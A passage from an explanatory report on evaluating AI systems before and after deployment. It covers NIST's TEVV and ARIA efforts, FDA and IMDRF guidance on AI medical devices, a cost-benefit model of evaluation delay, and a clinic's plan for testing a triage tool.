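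A later draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), comes closer to that question. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment that, like SCU-GenEval, starts from an organisation's own objectives instead of an available benchmark. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026.

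NIST is also trying out tests with people in its ARIA programme. The programme combines feedback from human testers with experts' assessments, and evaluators can look at the components behind an overall result, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. A buyer could use such a breakdown to check whether a system meets minimum requirements on individual components, because a single score can hide a failure on one of them.

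Medical devices face more binding rules. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes a paper in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed that makers test many AI devices mainly on past data or static benchmarks. The FDA considers these tests useful for a basic understanding of performance but poor predictors of how a device will behave in changing clinical conditions. According to Mondaq's *FDA seeks input on real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices* (2025), the FDA used the paper to ask for ideas, including on what should trigger a reassessment, and set no new requirements.

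The FDA advises in separate draft guidance, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, that manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor performance after sale. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of device regulators, covers a device's whole life, from planning to withdrawal.

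The FDA has relaxed its oversight of some tools whose recommendations clinicians can review independently, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. This makes it easier to introduce useful tools, but the safeguard depends on clinicians reviewing the recommendations well. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians often did not fully follow sound warnings. Testing how clinicians use a tool would therefore be particularly valuable where the regulator relies on their judgement.

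### Is full evaluation too slow?

The clinic's plan takes about three months before general use, and suppliers may replace a model in that time. Published trials, such as the British and Kenyan ones, take even longer. A developer could reasonably object that careful evaluation always describes an outdated system. NIST acknowledges that benchmarks are particularly useful to organisations with little time, expertise or money.

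Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that the cost of evaluation is small compared with the cost of the harms it can prevent. That is true of some decisions, but their comparison leaves out the cost of delaying a good system. Let *q* be the chance that an evaluation prevents a bad rollout, *L* the loss from that rollout, *c* the cost of the evaluation, *m* the months of delay and *B* the monthly benefit of a good system. If the evaluation always reaches the right answer, it is worthwhile when

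*qL* > *c* + (1 − *q*)*mB*.

Suppose a bad rollout of DevAssist would cost $10 million, the evaluation costs $500,000 and takes three months, and a good system would be worth $1 million a month. The company should evaluate it only if the chance of preventing a bad rollout is above about 27%. Without the delay, the threshold would be 5%. Mansouri and Arai used similar logic to calculate break-even costs for extra measurements. A limited release reduces the loss from delay because some people benefit during the evaluation, although a bad system may harm others.

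Mondal and Bhardwaj also suggest replacing some fieldwork with simulated users. In their hypothetical example, a simulation predicts in nine days that junior engineers will lose 23% of their unaided skill, a result that would otherwise require a year-long study. They accept that simulations can share the blind spots of the models they help to test. They would not let a simulation justify deployment by itself, and developers would first have to calibrate it against data from real users.

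That condition limits how much time a simulation can save. Someone has to complete the slow study at least once, and a new model may change people's behaviour enough to outdate the calibration. Without calibration, simulated patients can do much better than real ones, as they did in the British trial.

Mondal and Bhardwaj's other shortcut is a quick measure that researchers have checked against real outcomes for one group and goal, such as the quality of junior engineers' code. The clinic could use the share of emergencies a product catches. If the limited release confirms that patients get help sooner when this share rises, the clinic can use it to screen the next version in an afternoon.

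The 300 past emergencies, the nurses' baseline results and the patients' views on acceptable errors also remain useful when the model changes, but the clinic has to keep the messages secret so that suppliers cannot train on them. The clinic needs new evidence on the new version's error rates and its effect on nurses, though a short trial may be enough if the new version fails on the same kinds of messages as the old one.

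The clinic can also slow down model replacements. If a supplier updates its model every month, an eight-week release will always end with a different version from the one it started with. The clinic could ask for a contract that keeps the approved version available until the next one has passed the local test, and treat a supplier's refusal as a reason to choose another product.
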